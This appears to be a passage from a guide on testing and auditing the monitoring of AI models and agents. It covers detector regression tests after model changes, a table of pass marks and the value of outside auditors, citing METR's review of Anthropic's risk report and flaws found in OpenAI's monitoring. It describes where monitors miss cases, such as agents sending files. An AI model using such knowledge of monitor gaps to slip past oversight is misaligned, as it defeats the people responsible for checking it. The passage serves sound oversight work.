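A new model may phrase refusals differently, write longer reasoning or call tools in a new format, and any of these can cause errors in a detector tuned to the old model. The operator should repeat the tests before putting the new model into general use, and after changing a guard model, a detector prompt or the version of the gateway or inference server.

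The company should send the same 100 test cases to both the old and the new model. Even if the detector catches 60 cases with the old model and 58 with the new one, it may be missing 12 that it caught before and catching 10 that it missed. If nine of those 12 involve agents sending files, the company should keep using the old model for agents until it has fixed the detector. It also needs to run harmless requests from the log through the new model, because more false alarms could overload the reviewers.

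The following pass marks suit the company of 2,000 if an employee is on call for urgent alerts at night and at weekends.

| Test | How often | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 100 realistic cases given to the detector | Every three months and after each change of model | At least 52 caught, with an explanation for every newly missed case |
| One obvious case sent through the whole process | Every week | An alert within 5 minutes, and a reviewer opens it within 30 minutes if it is urgent or by the end of the next working day if not |
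| Reviewers' decisions on live tests | Every year | At least 90% correct |
| Suspension of a test account and a test agent | Every month | Neither can make a new request after 1 minute |
| Matching of gateway and server requests | Every day | No unexplained request after one working day |
| Deliberate stop of a test logger, and a harmless change of settings | Every month | An alert for each within 10 minutes |
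| Harmless traffic run through the detector | After each change of model | No more than 28 alerts for a normal day's traffic |

Someone outside the monitoring team should receive the results and have authority to delay a new model that fails. The company can tighten these marks as its detectors improve.

### What outside reviewers need to see

An operator that tests its own monitoring may miss the same faults in the tests as in the monitor. An outside reviewer can help, but only with access to unflattering material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers, who work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's internal version of the report.

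METR's reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Readers of the public version could not have made the same correction. Even the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions.

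Reviewers can find more flaws in a monitoring system when they have direct access to it. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two outside researchers with access to OpenAI's code, documentation and staff found several vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has since patched.

The company of 2,000 could invite an auditor once a year and let the auditor choose the cases, since the review team would probably choose its successes. The auditor should see missed test cases, alerts that reviewers closed and records of times when logging failed, along with the original text where privacy rules allow. If the auditor rereads 30 randomly chosen closed alerts and finds no mistakes, reviewers could still have closed up to about 10% of alerts wrongly. Rereading 300 would give a much tighter limit but take 25 hours.
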